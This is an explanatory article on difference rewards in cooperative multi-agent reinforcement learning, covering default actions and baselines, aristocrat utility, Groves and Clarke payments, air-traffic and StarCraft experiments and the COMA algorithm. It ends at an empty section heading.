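# Default actions and baselines in difference rewards for teams of learning agents

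## The credit problem in a team and the idea of a default action

A difference reward scores one member of a team when the team earns a single score. It is used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error which actions lead to high scores. To compute an agent's difference reward, a designer takes the team's score and subtracts the score the team would have earned if that agent had taken a default action and the others had acted as they did. The default may be doing nothing or some standard action, though some designers instead subtract the average score over several possible actions. The idea goes back to Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), a technical report from NASA's Ames Research Center. Researchers still disagree about what to subtract, or whether to subtract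 anything.

### Learning from a shared score

In a team, several agents act at once. Each chooses its action using a policy, a rule that usually assigns a probability to each available action. The joint action, written a, lists every agent's action, and the environment returns a single number for it, the team reward G(a). Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give coordinated traffic signals and the interacting components of a factory as examples. The simplest way to train such a team is to give every agent G as its own reward.

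An agent can learn little about its own contribution from a shared team reward. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) simulates eight hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft fighting a spreading fire. Under a shared reward, crews that hold back the fire, repeat another crew's work or achieve nothing all receive the same score for a given step. Teams of language models have the same difficulty in long transcripts. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) criticizes uniform credit for giving one pivotal message the same weight as routine chatter, in runs that can reach 1,500 coordinated steps.

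Luck averages out over many trials, so an agent trained on G does learn eventually, but it takes longer in a larger team. Suppose that each of agent 1's n − 1 teammates adds an independent random amount to G, with a standard deviation of 1, and that agent 1 has a better action which raises G by 1. The teammates' contributions together have a standard deviation of √(n − 1), which is 1 in a team of two and 10 in a team of 101. If agent 1 tries each of two actions m times and compares the average scores, the standard error of the comparison is √(2(n − 1)/m). To reduce that error to half the size of the effect, agent 1 needs m = 8(n − 1) trials of each action, which is 8 trials with one teammate and 800 with a hundred.

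Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in the worst case, algorithms that learn from a global reward alone need a number of examples that grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy after each trial so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. For these methods, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proved that the extra variance teammates' random choices add to an agent's adjustments is of an order linear in the number of agents.

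Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, measured how variance grows with team size. They used a one-step game in which each agent places one unit of demand on one of several resources and overloading penalizes every agent. The game is simple enough that they could compute the correct adjustment exactly. The variance around that adjustment rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500. They describe the growth as almost linear, but over the full range it was a little faster than that, since the team grew 300-fold and the variance about 640-fold.

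Wolpert and Tumer met the problem in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (2001), where they simulated players learning which nights to visit a bar that is dull when empty and unpleasant when crowded. Players rewarded with the total enjoyment of all visitors did adequately in small groups and worse as the group grew. Growth affected players with difference rewards much less. The paper compares the shared reward to stock options, which give every employee a stake in the company but work better in a small firm, because in a large one nobody can see how their own work moves the share price.

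### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Write c_i for the default action of agent i. The difference reward is then

D_i = G(a) − G(a with a_i replaced by c_i).

The other agents' actions are the same in both terms. The second term, which is subtracted, is the baseline. Using a default action is one way to compute it, and averaging over several of agent i's possible actions is another. Kuba and colleagues define a baseline more broadly, as any function of the situation and the other agents' actions that does not depend on the action agent i took.

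Wolpert and Tumer called their 1999 version the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, because it compares the actual world with one in which the agent "had never existed". In practice, they set the agent's part of the record to zero and scored the altered record. They wrote that a different value could make the reward easier or harder to learn from, and that one should properly choose the value that makes learning easiest, but they kept zero for simplicity. Later work has not settled how to choose the default. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) calls the choice potentially "problematic", and *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) proposes drawing the default at random from the agent's own past actions, so that it changes as the agent learns.

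### Two agents that work or idle

A small example shows the effect of the choice. Two agents each either work or idle. The team reward is 8 if both work, 9 if exactly one works and 0 if neither does. The job could be one that a single worker can easily finish alone, where a second worker gets in the way and lowers the reward by one point.

Suppose agent 1's default action is "idle". If both agents work, the team earns 8, but it would have earned 9 had agent 1 idled, so agent 1's reward for working is 8 − 9 = −1. If the teammate idles, agent 1's reward for working is 9 − 0 = +9. Its reward for idling is always 0, because the real action and the default are then the same. If the default is "work" instead, agent 1's reward for working is always 0, and its reward for idling is +1 when the teammate works and −9 when the teammate idles. The last row of the table gives the two actions equal weight,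 so the baseline is the mean of the two team rewards that agent 1 could have brought about, which is 8.5 when the teammate works and 4.5 when the teammate idles.

| Agent 1's reward | Teammate works: agent 1 works | Teammate works: agent 1 idles | Gap | Teammate idles: agent 1 works | Teammate idles: agent 1 idles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward, nothing subtracted | 8 | 9 | −1 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
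| Default "idle" | −1 | 0 | −1 | +9 | 0 | +9 |
| Default "work" | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −9 | +9 |
| Half-and-half average | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | +4.5 | −4.5 | +9 |

The gap columns, working minus idling, are the same in every row. This is no accident of the numbers. For a given action of the teammate, the baseline b is a fixed amount, and it drops out of any comparison between agent 1's actions:

[G(work) − b] − [G(idle) − b] = G(work) − G(idle).

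So in every row, agent 1's actions rank in the same order as under the team reward, whatever the teammate does. A reward with this property is order-preserving, which Wolpert and Tumer call "factored". The property fails once the baseline depends on the agent's actual action. In the extreme case, if a designer subtracted the actual team reward, agent 1 would receive 0 for every action.

The level and sign of the reward depend on the default action. When agent 1 rescues the job beside an idle teammate, its reward is +9, 0 or +4.5 depending on the default, although its action and the result are the same. Anyone who uses these figures to judge merit or set bonuses will reach three different conclusions. An agent that only compares its options will make the same choice under all three defaults, but one that learns from a limited number of noisy trials may still do better under one baseline than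 another.

The benefit of subtracting appears when there are many other agents. In the small example, with "idle" as the default, the difference reward for working varies more with the teammate's behaviour (from −1 to +9) than the plain team reward does (from 8 to 9). But suppose a hundred more agents contribute an amount X to the team reward, where X varies from trial to trial but does not depend on agent 1. When agent 1 works beside a working teammate, the plain team reward is now 8 + X, and X may be far larger than 8. The difference reward is (8 + X) − (9 + X), which is still −1. Wolpert and Tumer use an economy as an illustration. The way American output responds to a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois, hardly depends on what somebody in Los Angeles is doing, so a reward built from the difference can leave Los Angeles out.

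Teammate noise is the variation in an agent's reward caused by what other agents do. Wolpert and Tumer measured it in 2001 under the name "opacity". The amount that the subtraction in a difference reward removes depends on how separate the agents' effects are. Yang and Liu argue that under the usual credit methods, including difference rewards, the remaining noise still grows with team size. Difference rewards can still improve results. Moghaddasi kept the learning algorithm fixed and replaced the shared reward with a difference reward whose default deleted the agent's firefighting for one step. The burn score, which measures how long the map burned, fell from 26.6% to 20.9%, and the difference reward did better in all eight pairs of runs.

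### Free-riding and lazy agents

Much of the interest in individual rewards comes from the worry that some team members will do too little. This can happen for different reasons, so it helps to name each reason separately.

Free-riding is an incentive problem because a team member does all the work of an improvement but gets only a share of the benefit. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) gives the example of a member of a six-person team who could spend five hours on an improvement that saves the team twelve. A self-interested member skips the work because their share of the saving is only two hours, and the team is seven hours worse off. If the improvement saved 36 hours, the member's share would be six and they would do the work, so a large team does not make free-riding inevitable. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026)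 models the same incentives in a game for two identical players, with a common reward and a private penalty for effort, and finds stable outcomes in which one player does much less than the other and still receives a high payoff.

A lazy agent has learned to contribute little because its reward does not show what its actions are worth, and this can happen even when acting carries no penalty for the agent. The term comes from Sunehag and colleagues, who describe a two-player soccer team trained on the number of goals. One player becomes the better scorer. When the weaker one shoots, the result is on average much worse, so it learns to stop shooting. Every goal counts fully for both players, so the weaker one gains nothing for itself by holding back; it has just stopped practising. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports something similar in a pair of language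 models, one that plans the reasoning and one that carries it out. The second often produced blank output at intermediate steps, leaving the work to its partner, and the pair ended up with wrong answers.

In the example of the two agents, an idle agent beside a working one is neither free-riding nor lazy. Idling saves it no private cost, and its reward correctly shows that joining in would lower the team reward from 9 to 8. The team does best with one agent idle, so a trainer who required both to work would lose a point. The example becomes a case of free-riding if the agents split the team reward equally and working costs the worker 5. A lone worker then gets 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so neither agent works, although one worker would have left the pair 4 ahead after costs. If instead there is no cost and no split, and both agents idle because neither has discovered what its work is worth, they are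 lazy. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what an agent's action would have changed and what private cost it would have had, not just how often the agent acts.

### Four answers to what should be subtracted

The original answer, from Wolpert and Tumer, is to subtract from the team's reward what the team would have earned without the agent, or with the agent taking a fixed action instead. A second approach subtracts the team reward expected if the agent drew a new action from its own policy. This default gives the reward known as aristocrat utility and underlies the widely used COMA algorithm. A third approach borrows the Shapley value from game theory and averages the agent's marginal contribution over all orders in which the team could be assembled. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley-based credit to train a language-model planner and its workers.

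The remaining option is to subtract nothing agent-specific and rely on large amounts of training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents this way, with one common learning signal and no estimate of any agent's contribution. The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

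## Comparing with the agent's absence or another fixed default

The oldest baseline, and the easiest to defend, is the agent's absence. Subtracting the team's reward without the agent from its reward with the agent gives the agent's marginal contribution. This counts the harm the agent does to others as well as the good, and a designer can often compute it from the few things the agent affected.

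A traffic example in Wolpert and Tumer (2002), *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, shows both advantages. Six drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each with a bottleneck and a long road. The first route starts with its bottleneck and the second ends with it. Each car's cost is 10 units times the number of cars on a bottleneck, and 50 units plus 1 per car on a long road. With three drivers on each route, everyone has a cost of 30 + 53 = 83. Then a short road opens (10 units plus 1 per car) that lets a driver use both bottlenecks and skip both long roads. A driver who switches to it from the first route has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2 units, but adds a fourth car to the second bottleneck, and the total for all six drivers rises from 498 to 524. If everyone minimizes their own cost, two drivers end up on each of the three paths and each driver's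 cost is 92, more than before the road existed, which is known as Braess' paradox.

Now suppose the team reward is minus the total cost, and each driver's reward is its marginal contribution. Without the driver who is considering switching, the total cost for the other five would be 393. That driver's reward is therefore 393 − 498 = −105 for staying and 393 − 524 = −131 for switching, so it stays.

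The −105 combines the driver's own delay of 83 units with the 22 units of delay it causes others. *A Comprehensive Survey of Potential Game Approaches to Wireless Networks* (Yamamoto, 2015) gives the general form as an agent's own payoff minus the loss its participation causes everyone else. Calculating the 22 takes little information. Two other cars shared both the bottleneck and the long road with the driver, and each lost 10 units on the first and 1 on the second. Cars on other roads have the same delay with or without this driver, so they don't affect the calculation. Similarly, a player in the bar game needs only the attendance on the night it went. By contrast, Wolpert and Tumer point out that a shared reward would require sending every router the throughput of the whole network at every step, which is usually infeasible.

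The agent may still lack the local information it needs. Yamamoto describes three pairs of transmitters and receivers sharing two channels. If each pair keeps moving to whichever channel gives it less interference, the three can cycle through the same six arrangements forever. The cycling stops once each pair also counts the interference it causes at the other receivers, because any move that improves its score then lowers the interference in the whole network. But each pair then has to estimate the interference it causes, or the other pairs have to report it.

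In simulated data networks, Wolpert and Tumer found costs per packet up to 32% higher when routers chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets than when they learned from a reward of this kind. The selfish routers did worse even though they knew the costs exactly and the learners only had estimates. The result is a good argument against selfish routing, but it doesn't show how a shared team reward would have done.

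### The wonderful life utility and its clamping parameter

The wonderful life utility is the difference reward D_i defined earlier, with a default c_i that the designer fixes in advance. Wolpert and Tumer call replacing the agent's action "clamping", and c_i is the clamping parameter. In the routing work they set it to zero, which removes the agent from the record. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert instead choose it from the agent's possible moves. The two versions agree when those moves include a null action, such as a fire crew standing down for a step. Otherwise they differ, and zero may represent something the agent could never do.

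Nobody works out how events would have unfolded without the agent, and the edited record may even break the laws that govern the system. Wolpert and Tumer regard this as a crucial strength, since a designer then needs only the record, the formula for G and a list of what the agent's action influenced. (Everything on that list has to be clamped too, a requirement that matters most when actions have effects over time.)

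### Groves's managers and Clarke's public goods

By the early 1970s, economists had arrived at the same subtraction while working on a different problem. Their agents were people who might lie to the organizer about their private information.

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, considered a conglomerate whose head allocates resources among divisions. Each manager knows the conditions in one division and reports them. A manager who simply keeps the division's profit may gain from a false report, because the report influences the allocation. Groves proposed this rule instead:

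pay of manager i = profit of division i + expected profit of all other divisions − A_i.

The head calculates the middle term from the managers' reports. The first two terms together track the profit of the whole firm, so the manager does best by reporting truthfully and running the division well. A_i is a constant, which Groves compared to the price of a franchise. Holmstrom (1979) stated more generally that the extra term can be anything that does not depend on the manager's own report. A designer of difference rewards has the same freedom in choosing a baseline.

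Groves also considered ordinary profit sharing, the counterpart of a shared team reward. It too gives managers a reason to make the right decisions, and it requires less of the head. But one manager's poor decision lowers everyone's pay, so pay does not distinguish good managers from bad ones.

*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) had already applied a similar idea to goods that everyone shares. People state how much they would pay for each level of provision, and each pays a fixed charge plus a variable one. The fixed charge depends on what the others state and on a price assigned to the person beforehand, so nobody can lower their fixed charge by understating demand. If someone states no demand, the scheme uses the assigned price instead. Clarke's original default was therefore a value picked by hand, and he suggested that a court might set it.

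The modern version, known as the Clarke pivot payment, leaves the person out. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* gives the formula for auctions, in which a bidder pays the highest total value the others could have had without it, minus the value they get with it. If the bids for one item are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8. With honest bids, the winner keeps 2, which is a difference reward with a removal default, because it equals the total value with the winner present (10) minus the total without it (8).

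In the auction, the auctioneer keeps the other bids fixed and reallocates the item as if the winner were absent. If the auctioneer only deleted the winner from the existing allocation, nobody would have the item and the baseline would be 0. Someone who valued the item at 5 could then bid 9, beat a rival bid of 8 and come out 5 ahead, although the item was worth more to the rival. The baseline would depend on the bidder's action, because that action had decided what the rival got.

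Software agents make part of this machinery unnecessary, namely the auctions and other devices that elicit honesty. Wolpert and Tumer observed in their 1999 report that a designer who writes an agent's reward controls its whole "psychology". The agent therefore has no earlier private interest that the designer must work around.

### What the rewards add up to

Marginal contributions need not sum to the team reward. Suppose two workers complete a job worth 10, and the default is "idle":

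| How the job works | Team reward when both work | Reward to each worker | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either worker could do it alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Each worker adds 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| The job fails unless both work | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In the first row, either worker could have done the job without the other, so both get nothing even though somebody had to do it. In the last row, the job needed both workers, so each is credited with all 10 units. If a job needed a hundred workers, their rewards would add up to a hundred times its value.

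If the default were "work" instead, each worker would get 0 in every row when both work, and a worker who idled beside a working partner would get 0, −5 or −10. The gain from working rather than idling is the same as before, but it now comes from avoiding a penalty instead of earning a bonus. If rewards are paid in money, the designer can therefore use the default to change the total payment without changing what any single worker gains by working.

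*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) describes a class of games in which each addition is worth less the more the team already has, and the agents' difference rewards cannot sum to more than the team's total value. If the team's value is the sum of the values of the items it secures, an agent is rewarded only for items that no other agent secured, so two agents who cover the same item both get nothing for it. Jobs with several indispensable workers fall outside this class.

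None of this matters much when the reward is just a number inside a training program. Groves likewise noted that if managers' compensation is only a "success indicator", it need not add up to any particular share of profit. Deficits and surpluses matter more when the payments are real money. Ausubel and Milgrom quote William Vickrey's 1961 warning that an agency using such rules to trade with both buyers and sellers would pay out more than it took in. Clarke's scheme has the opposite problem, since contributions always cover the cost of the good and usually exceed it. He suggested returning the expected surplus as a lump sum before anyone states a demand, so that the refund could not influence the stated demands.

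### Collusion

The guarantees behind these payments cover one agent changing its action while the others keep theirs, but two agents acting together can break them. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine an auction of two spectrum licenses. One bidder wants only the pair and values it at $2 billion. Two smaller bidders each want one license, which they value at $0.5 billion, and they lose if everyone bids honestly. But if each of them bids $2 billion, both win and pay nothing, because each one's price is the value the others could have had without it minus the value they have with it, and both values are $2 billion on the stated bids. The licenses then go to firms that value them at $1 billion in total instead of the one that values them at $2 billion.

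A single firm could do the same by bidding under two names. Similarly, a worker who does a job worth 10 alone earns 10 as one agent, but earns 20 in total by registering as two agents that each do an indispensable half.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that these weaknesses disappear if every bidder treats the items as substitutes, but that one bidder who doesn't is enough to bring them back for some values of the other bids. Clarke was less worried about collusion. He calculated that with more than ten participants and an average gap of 10% between assigned prices and the prices derived from others' demands, the surplus participants could save by colluding was at most 0.05% of the cost. He also argued that collusion would not change the amount of the public good. In the license auction, collusion changes who wins, so his conclusion does not hold in every setting.

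Agents rewarded for measured results cannot profit from false bids, but their interests as a group can still differ from the team's. Suppose two agents each choose plan A or plan B. Plan A produces 10 if both follow it and nothing if only one does. Plan B produces 6 for each agent that follows it. If both choose B, the team earns 12 and each agent's marginal contribution is 6. If both choose A, the team earns 10, but each agent's contribution is also 10. Neither agent gains by leaving either arrangement alone, but a pair that could make agreements would settle on A and collect 20 between them instead of 12. Under a shared reward the pair would choose B, so the subtraction, though harmless for any one agent, can give a coalition a motive to choose the plan that is worse for the team.

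### Air traffic control in simulation

*Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management* (Tumer and Agogino, 2007) describes an early test on a realistic problem. The test used FACET, a NASA simulator of US airspace, with 300 aircraft heading for one or two congested areas. The agents were "fixes", ground locations that flight plans pass through. Each agent chose how many miles of separation to require between approaching aircraft. More separation eased congestion downstream but caused delays upstream, and the team reward penalized both congestion and delays.

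To compute the difference reward, the experimenters replaced an agent's action with a fixed constant. They wrote that "in many situations" this can amount to removing the agent, but did not report the value they used. They reran the simulator once for each agent, so a team of 20 needed 21 runs per learning step, including the original run with every agent's actual action.

To save computing time, they also tried estimating the second term. The slow part of each run was counting the aircraft in each sector, while turning the counts into penalties took microseconds. Each agent therefore kept a table of the average counts that followed each of its actions. The method estimated the counts under the default by subtracting the average for the action taken from the actual counts and adding the average for the default. A variant added the overall average instead. Both rely on the agents' effects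 on the counts being roughly additive, which was plausible because only one agent typically affected each aircraft.

The table shows scores for 20 agents and two congested areas, averaged over 30 trials. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Simulator runs | Learning steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full difference reward | 44,100 | 2,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimate using the overall average | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
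| Estimate using the fixed default | 2,100 | 2,100 | −234.4 |
| Full difference reward | 2,100 | 100 | −277.0 |
| Shared team reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random plans | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

The full difference reward beat the shared one even when both used the same number of simulator runs, which gave the difference reward only a twentieth of the learning steps. The estimates did even better with the same number of runs. Across their experiments, Tumer and Agogino reported up to 45% less congestion than with a shared reward and up to 67% less than with random search, which they described as a current industry approach. Their follow-up, *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, also let agents delay departures and reroute flights, and reported up to 80% less congestion than with a shared reward.

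The study is evidence that the idea worked outside toy games. Its agents were simple learners that kept a table of values and got their reward at once, so it provides little evidence about modern networks trained over long sequences of actions. The results also show that a difference reward is only as good as the team reward inside it. When the team reward gave delay no weight, every method eliminated congestion by blocking all the traffic.

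### Tasks with no way to do nothing

Removing a driver from a road means one fewer car, but in many tasks an agent's absence has no such obvious meaning. An agent that controls the temperature of a chemical reactor has to set some temperature, and replacing its action with zero could mean anything from the freezing point to a setting the equipment cannot reach. The air traffic agents had a similar problem, because aircraft cross a fix whether or not an agent is there to space them out.

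Removing an agent is sometimes easy to define but creates a situation the team never encounters. If one of two robots carrying a table vanishes, the table falls, and a trained pair may never have dropped one. Deleting one message from a conversation between language models can be just as artificial.

The standard reply is that an odd default doesn't change how actions rank. Tumer and Wolpert note that the wonderful life utility is order-preserving for any clamping parameter. The imagined fall of the table changes the robot's reward by the same amount whether the robot lifts well or badly, so lifting well still earns a higher reward. This reply holds as long as someone can work out what G would be if the table fell, which is easy with a formula for G. If G comes from observing real outcomes, or from a model trained on them, there may be no data on falling tables, and the error in a guess may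 vary between situations.

Some defaults can also make learning harder by adding noise to an agent's reward. In the earlier example of two agents who work or idle, the default "idle" made the reward for working vary more than the team reward did. If an agent's absence would cause a disaster whose size depends on what its teammates do, subtracting the team reward for that disaster adds noise from the teammates' actions.

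It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. In the routing paper, Wolpert and Tumer wrote that the clamping value can affect performance, but that within wide ranges it does not affect whether the method beats alternatives such as a shared reward. Results for fixed defaults were less encouraging in Tumer and Wolpert's experiment with imperfect devices. Each device had a fixed measurement error, and each agent decided whether to include its device in a group whose errors should cancel out. A null action was available, because an agent could leave its device out. A larger collection offers more ways to cancel errors, but as it grew to 1,000 devices, agents with a fixed default improved only about as fast as random choice did, while agents whose baseline averaged over their own actions improved faster.

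A designer can try several defaults and keep the one that trains best, but this means repeating the training for each one. The averaging variant in the air traffic study avoids the choice. It did slightly better than the estimate based on a fixed default at every team size tested except 50 agents. Tumer and Agogino attribute this to the averaging variant having more data to learn from, since every learning step helps to estimate the overall average, but only the steps on which an agent happens to take the default action help to estimate that action's effects.

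## Comparing with the agent's own average behaviour

A designer who doesn't want to choose a default action can use the agent's average behaviour instead. The baseline is then the team reward expected if the agent drew a new action from its policy while its teammates' actions stayed the same. An action earns a positive reward if it produces a higher team reward than the agent's policy does on average in that situation, and a negative reward if it produces a lower one.

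The main advantage of this comparison is that it stays close to what actually happens, while a removal default often does not. An analyst who judges a goalkeeper's dive against the goalkeeper's usual dives needs only a record of those dives. The standard also rises as the agent improves, so a dive that beat the average in the first season may be average by the third and earn nothing extra.

The same property makes this baseline a poor measure of merit. A goalkeeper who makes the same excellent dive every time gets a reward of zero, because each dive matches the goalkeeper's average behaviour. This does no harm in training, since an agent that never varies its action has nothing to compare. But anyone setting bonuses would want a removal default or something similar.

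### Why the policy average keeps teammate noise low

In their 2001 paper, Wolpert and Tumer called the resulting reward "aristocrat utility". Write π_i(a′) for the probability that agent i picks action a′, and Ḡ for the average over its policy with the other agents' actions held fixed:

Ḡ = Σ π_i(a′) · G(a with a_i replaced by a′), summed over agent i's possible actions a′.

Aristocrat utility is G − Ḡ. The mathematical argument for it concerns teammate noise. Let b be any baseline that depends only on the other agents' actions. Subtracting b leaves the gaps between agent i's actions unchanged, so the signal is the same for every b, and the best baseline is the one that leaves the least noise. For each of the agent's actions, measure the noise as the variance of G − b while the teammates' actions vary, then average over the agent's actions using its policy's probabilities. Now split the reward:

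G − b = (G − Ḡ) + (Ḡ − b).

For any given behaviour of the teammates, G − Ḡ averages to zero over the agent's actions, while Ḡ − b is the same for all of them. If the teammates choose independently of the agent, the covariance between the two parts therefore cancels in the average, which leaves

average noise = (average variance of G − Ḡ) + (variance of Ḡ − b).

The baseline appears only in the last term, which is never negative and is zero when b equals Ḡ or differs from it by a constant.

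We can check this with the earlier example of two agents who each work or idle. The team earns 8 if both work, 9 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose agent 1 works 80% of the time and its teammate works half the time.

| Subtracted from the team reward | Variance when agent 1 works | Variance when agent 1 idles | Average, weighted 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 20.25 | 4.25 |
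| Reward with agent 1 idle | 25 | 0 | 20 |
| Reward with agent 1 working | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Half-and-half average | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Agent 1's own average | 1 | 16 | 4 |

Subtracting the agent's own average gives the lowest figure. Subtracting nothing does almost as well, but only because there is a single teammate. The hundred extra agents in the earlier example would add their variance to the top row only. "Work" is a much better default than "idle" here because agent 1 usually works, so the reward for working is close to its average.

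Wolpert and Tumer defined a reward's opacity as its sensitivity to the other agents divided by its sensitivity to the agent's own move. They showed that, under "usually benign approximations", using the policy average as the baseline minimizes expected opacity. Tumer and Wolpert later used the inverse ratio, which they called learnability, and reached the same baseline with a similar proviso.

### A reward that depends on the policy it trains

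Wolpert and Tumer identified what they called a self-consistency problem in their aristocrat utility. Its baseline depends on the agent's action probabilities, which change as the agent learns from the reward. The reward is then no longer the aristocrat utility for the agent's current policy.

Comparing with the agent's own average behaviour can mislead a learner that remembers what each action earned. Suppose that, with the teammates' actions held fixed, actions A, B and C give team rewards of 10, 11 and 0. Early in training the agent nearly always picks C, so the baseline is close to 0 and a rare trial of A earns almost +10. Later it nearly always picks B, so the baseline is close to 11 and B earns about 0. In the agent's records A now looks better than B by about 10 points, although it is worse by 1. The agent can correct the record only by trying A, the worse action, again. The simulated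 bar visitors in the 2001 paper kept records of this kind, giving less weight to older entries.

To avoid the problem, the paper used an approximation. Each player in the bar game chose among seven weekly attendance patterns, which in the simplest version meant one night out of seven. A move is then a list of seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen night and 0 for the rest. If a player is equally likely to choose any night, its average move is one seventh in every place, so the default replaces the player with a seventh of a visitor on each night. No player could make this move, which the paper calls "illegal", but total enjoyment can still be calculated with fractions. The default stays the same as the player learns, so the reward is an ordinary difference reward.

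This method assumes that every move is equally likely, which soon becomes false as the agents learn. Wolpert and Tumer called the assumption "clearly very crude". As a further simplification, the method uses the reward of the average move instead of the average of the rewards. The two are exactly equal only in special cases, such as when G is a linear function of the agent's move.

The second simplification sometimes adds no noise. In the example of the two agents, the team reward can be extended to fractional numbers of workers with the formula 14y − 5y², which gives 0, 9 and 8 for y = 0, 1 and 2. Replacing agent 1 with 0.8 of a worker gives a baseline of 9.0 beside a working teammate and 8.0 beside an idle one. The true averages are 8.2 and 7.2, so the approximation is too high by 0.8 in both cases. This constant error adds no noise, but the error would add noise if the curvature of the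 team reward varied with what the teammates do.

In the bar simulations, players with the average-move default quickly reached the best possible total enjoyment when each chose one night. With "stay at home" as the default, they reached a fairly good level, but it did worse than the average move in every version of the game. A default of attending every night did badly when players chose one night but caught up when they chose six, as the theory predicts, because going out on all seven nights is then close to the average move. The average-move default was also less sensitive to how much the players experimented. However, it requires knowing the attendance on all seven nights, not only on those when the player went.

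Closeness to the average may also explain a result in *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari. They simulated 100 agents that each picked three of four music formats. A default of choosing all four formats worked better than a default of choosing none, which they compare to Groves's payment rule. If an agent is equally likely to leave out any format, its average move is three quarters of each, which is much closer to "all four" than to "none".

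### COMA: the policy average from a learned critic

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, turned aristocrat utility into an algorithm for neural networks. They called it COMA. It relies on a critic, a learned model that predicts the team's future reward from a situation and the actions taken. Each agent sees only its own surroundings, but the single critic sees the whole situation and every agent's action. That is possible because the critic is only necessary during training. The algorithm repeats five steps:

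1. The agents play with their current policies, and the program records the situations, actions and team rewards.
2. The program adjusts the critic so that its predictions fit the recorded rewards better.
3. For each agent at each moment, the critic takes the situation and the other agents' actual actions as input, and outputs one value for every action the agent could have taken.
4. The program averages these values using the agent's own probabilities and subtracts the average from the value of the action the agent took. The result is the agent's advantage.
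5. Each policy shifts towards actions with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one.

If Q is the critic's prediction and s the situation, the advantage is

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ π_i(a′) · Q(s, a with a_i replaced by a′).

Suppose a soldier can attack, retreat or stand still, and the critic assigns these actions values of 50, 42 and 30 when its teammates' actions are fixed. The soldier chooses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the average value is 25 + 12.6 + 6 = 43.6. Attacking has an advantage of +6.4, retreating −1.6 and standing still −13.6. If the soldier later attacks 90% of the time, retreats 8% and stands still 2%, the average rises to 48.96 and the advantage of attacking falls to +1.04. Foerster and colleagues attribute COMA's steadier training partly to this effect, because the adjustments get smaller as a policy settles on one action.

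According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), COMA computes the difference from a learned critic rather than from a model of the environment. This suited the tests, which used the video game StarCraft, because the experimenters could not freely reset the game to an earlier moment and try another action. Step 3 also takes little computation. With five agents and ten actions each, a critic with an output for every joint action would need 100,000 outputs, but COMA's critic needs ten.

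The baseline still depends on the policy, so Foerster and colleagues had to explain why the self-consistency problem does not return. In step 5, the program multiplies the advantage by the gradient of log π_i, which is the direction of change that makes the chosen action more likely. For a baseline b that does not depend on the chosen action, the expected contribution is

b · Σ π_i(a′) ∇log π_i(a′) = b · ∇ Σ π_i(a′) = b · ∇1 = 0.

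An agent's action probabilities always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise together, and the baseline's effects on them cancel on average. The baseline can therefore change at every step without changing the expected direction of learning. The critic predicts the team reward rather than the advantage, so its stored values don't go out of date just because the baseline changes.

In the StarCraft tests, small teams fought the game's built-in opponent. A separate agent controlled each unit and saw only as far as its weapons could reach. The team earned points for the damage it inflicted, minus half the damage it took, with bonuses for kills and for winning. The table shows the average percentage of games won over 35 training runs. The methods in the "ordinary baseline" column also used a central critic but subtracted the reward expected when all agents' actions vary, so the difference between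 that column and COMA's shows the effect of the baseline.

| Team | COMA | Central critic, ordinary baseline | Better of two independent learners | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 87 | 83 | 56 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 81 | 71 | 63 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 82 | 76 | 57 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 47 | 39 | 27 | 63 |

COMA had the highest average win rate of the learning methods for every team, although its lead with three marines was within the margin of error. With the mixed team of dragoons and zealots, it did worse on average than a simple script that ran into range and attacked one enemy at a time. The results were good for 2017, but the teams had at most five members, and in later work COMA did poorly on harder StarCraft maps.

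### Computing the average without a critic

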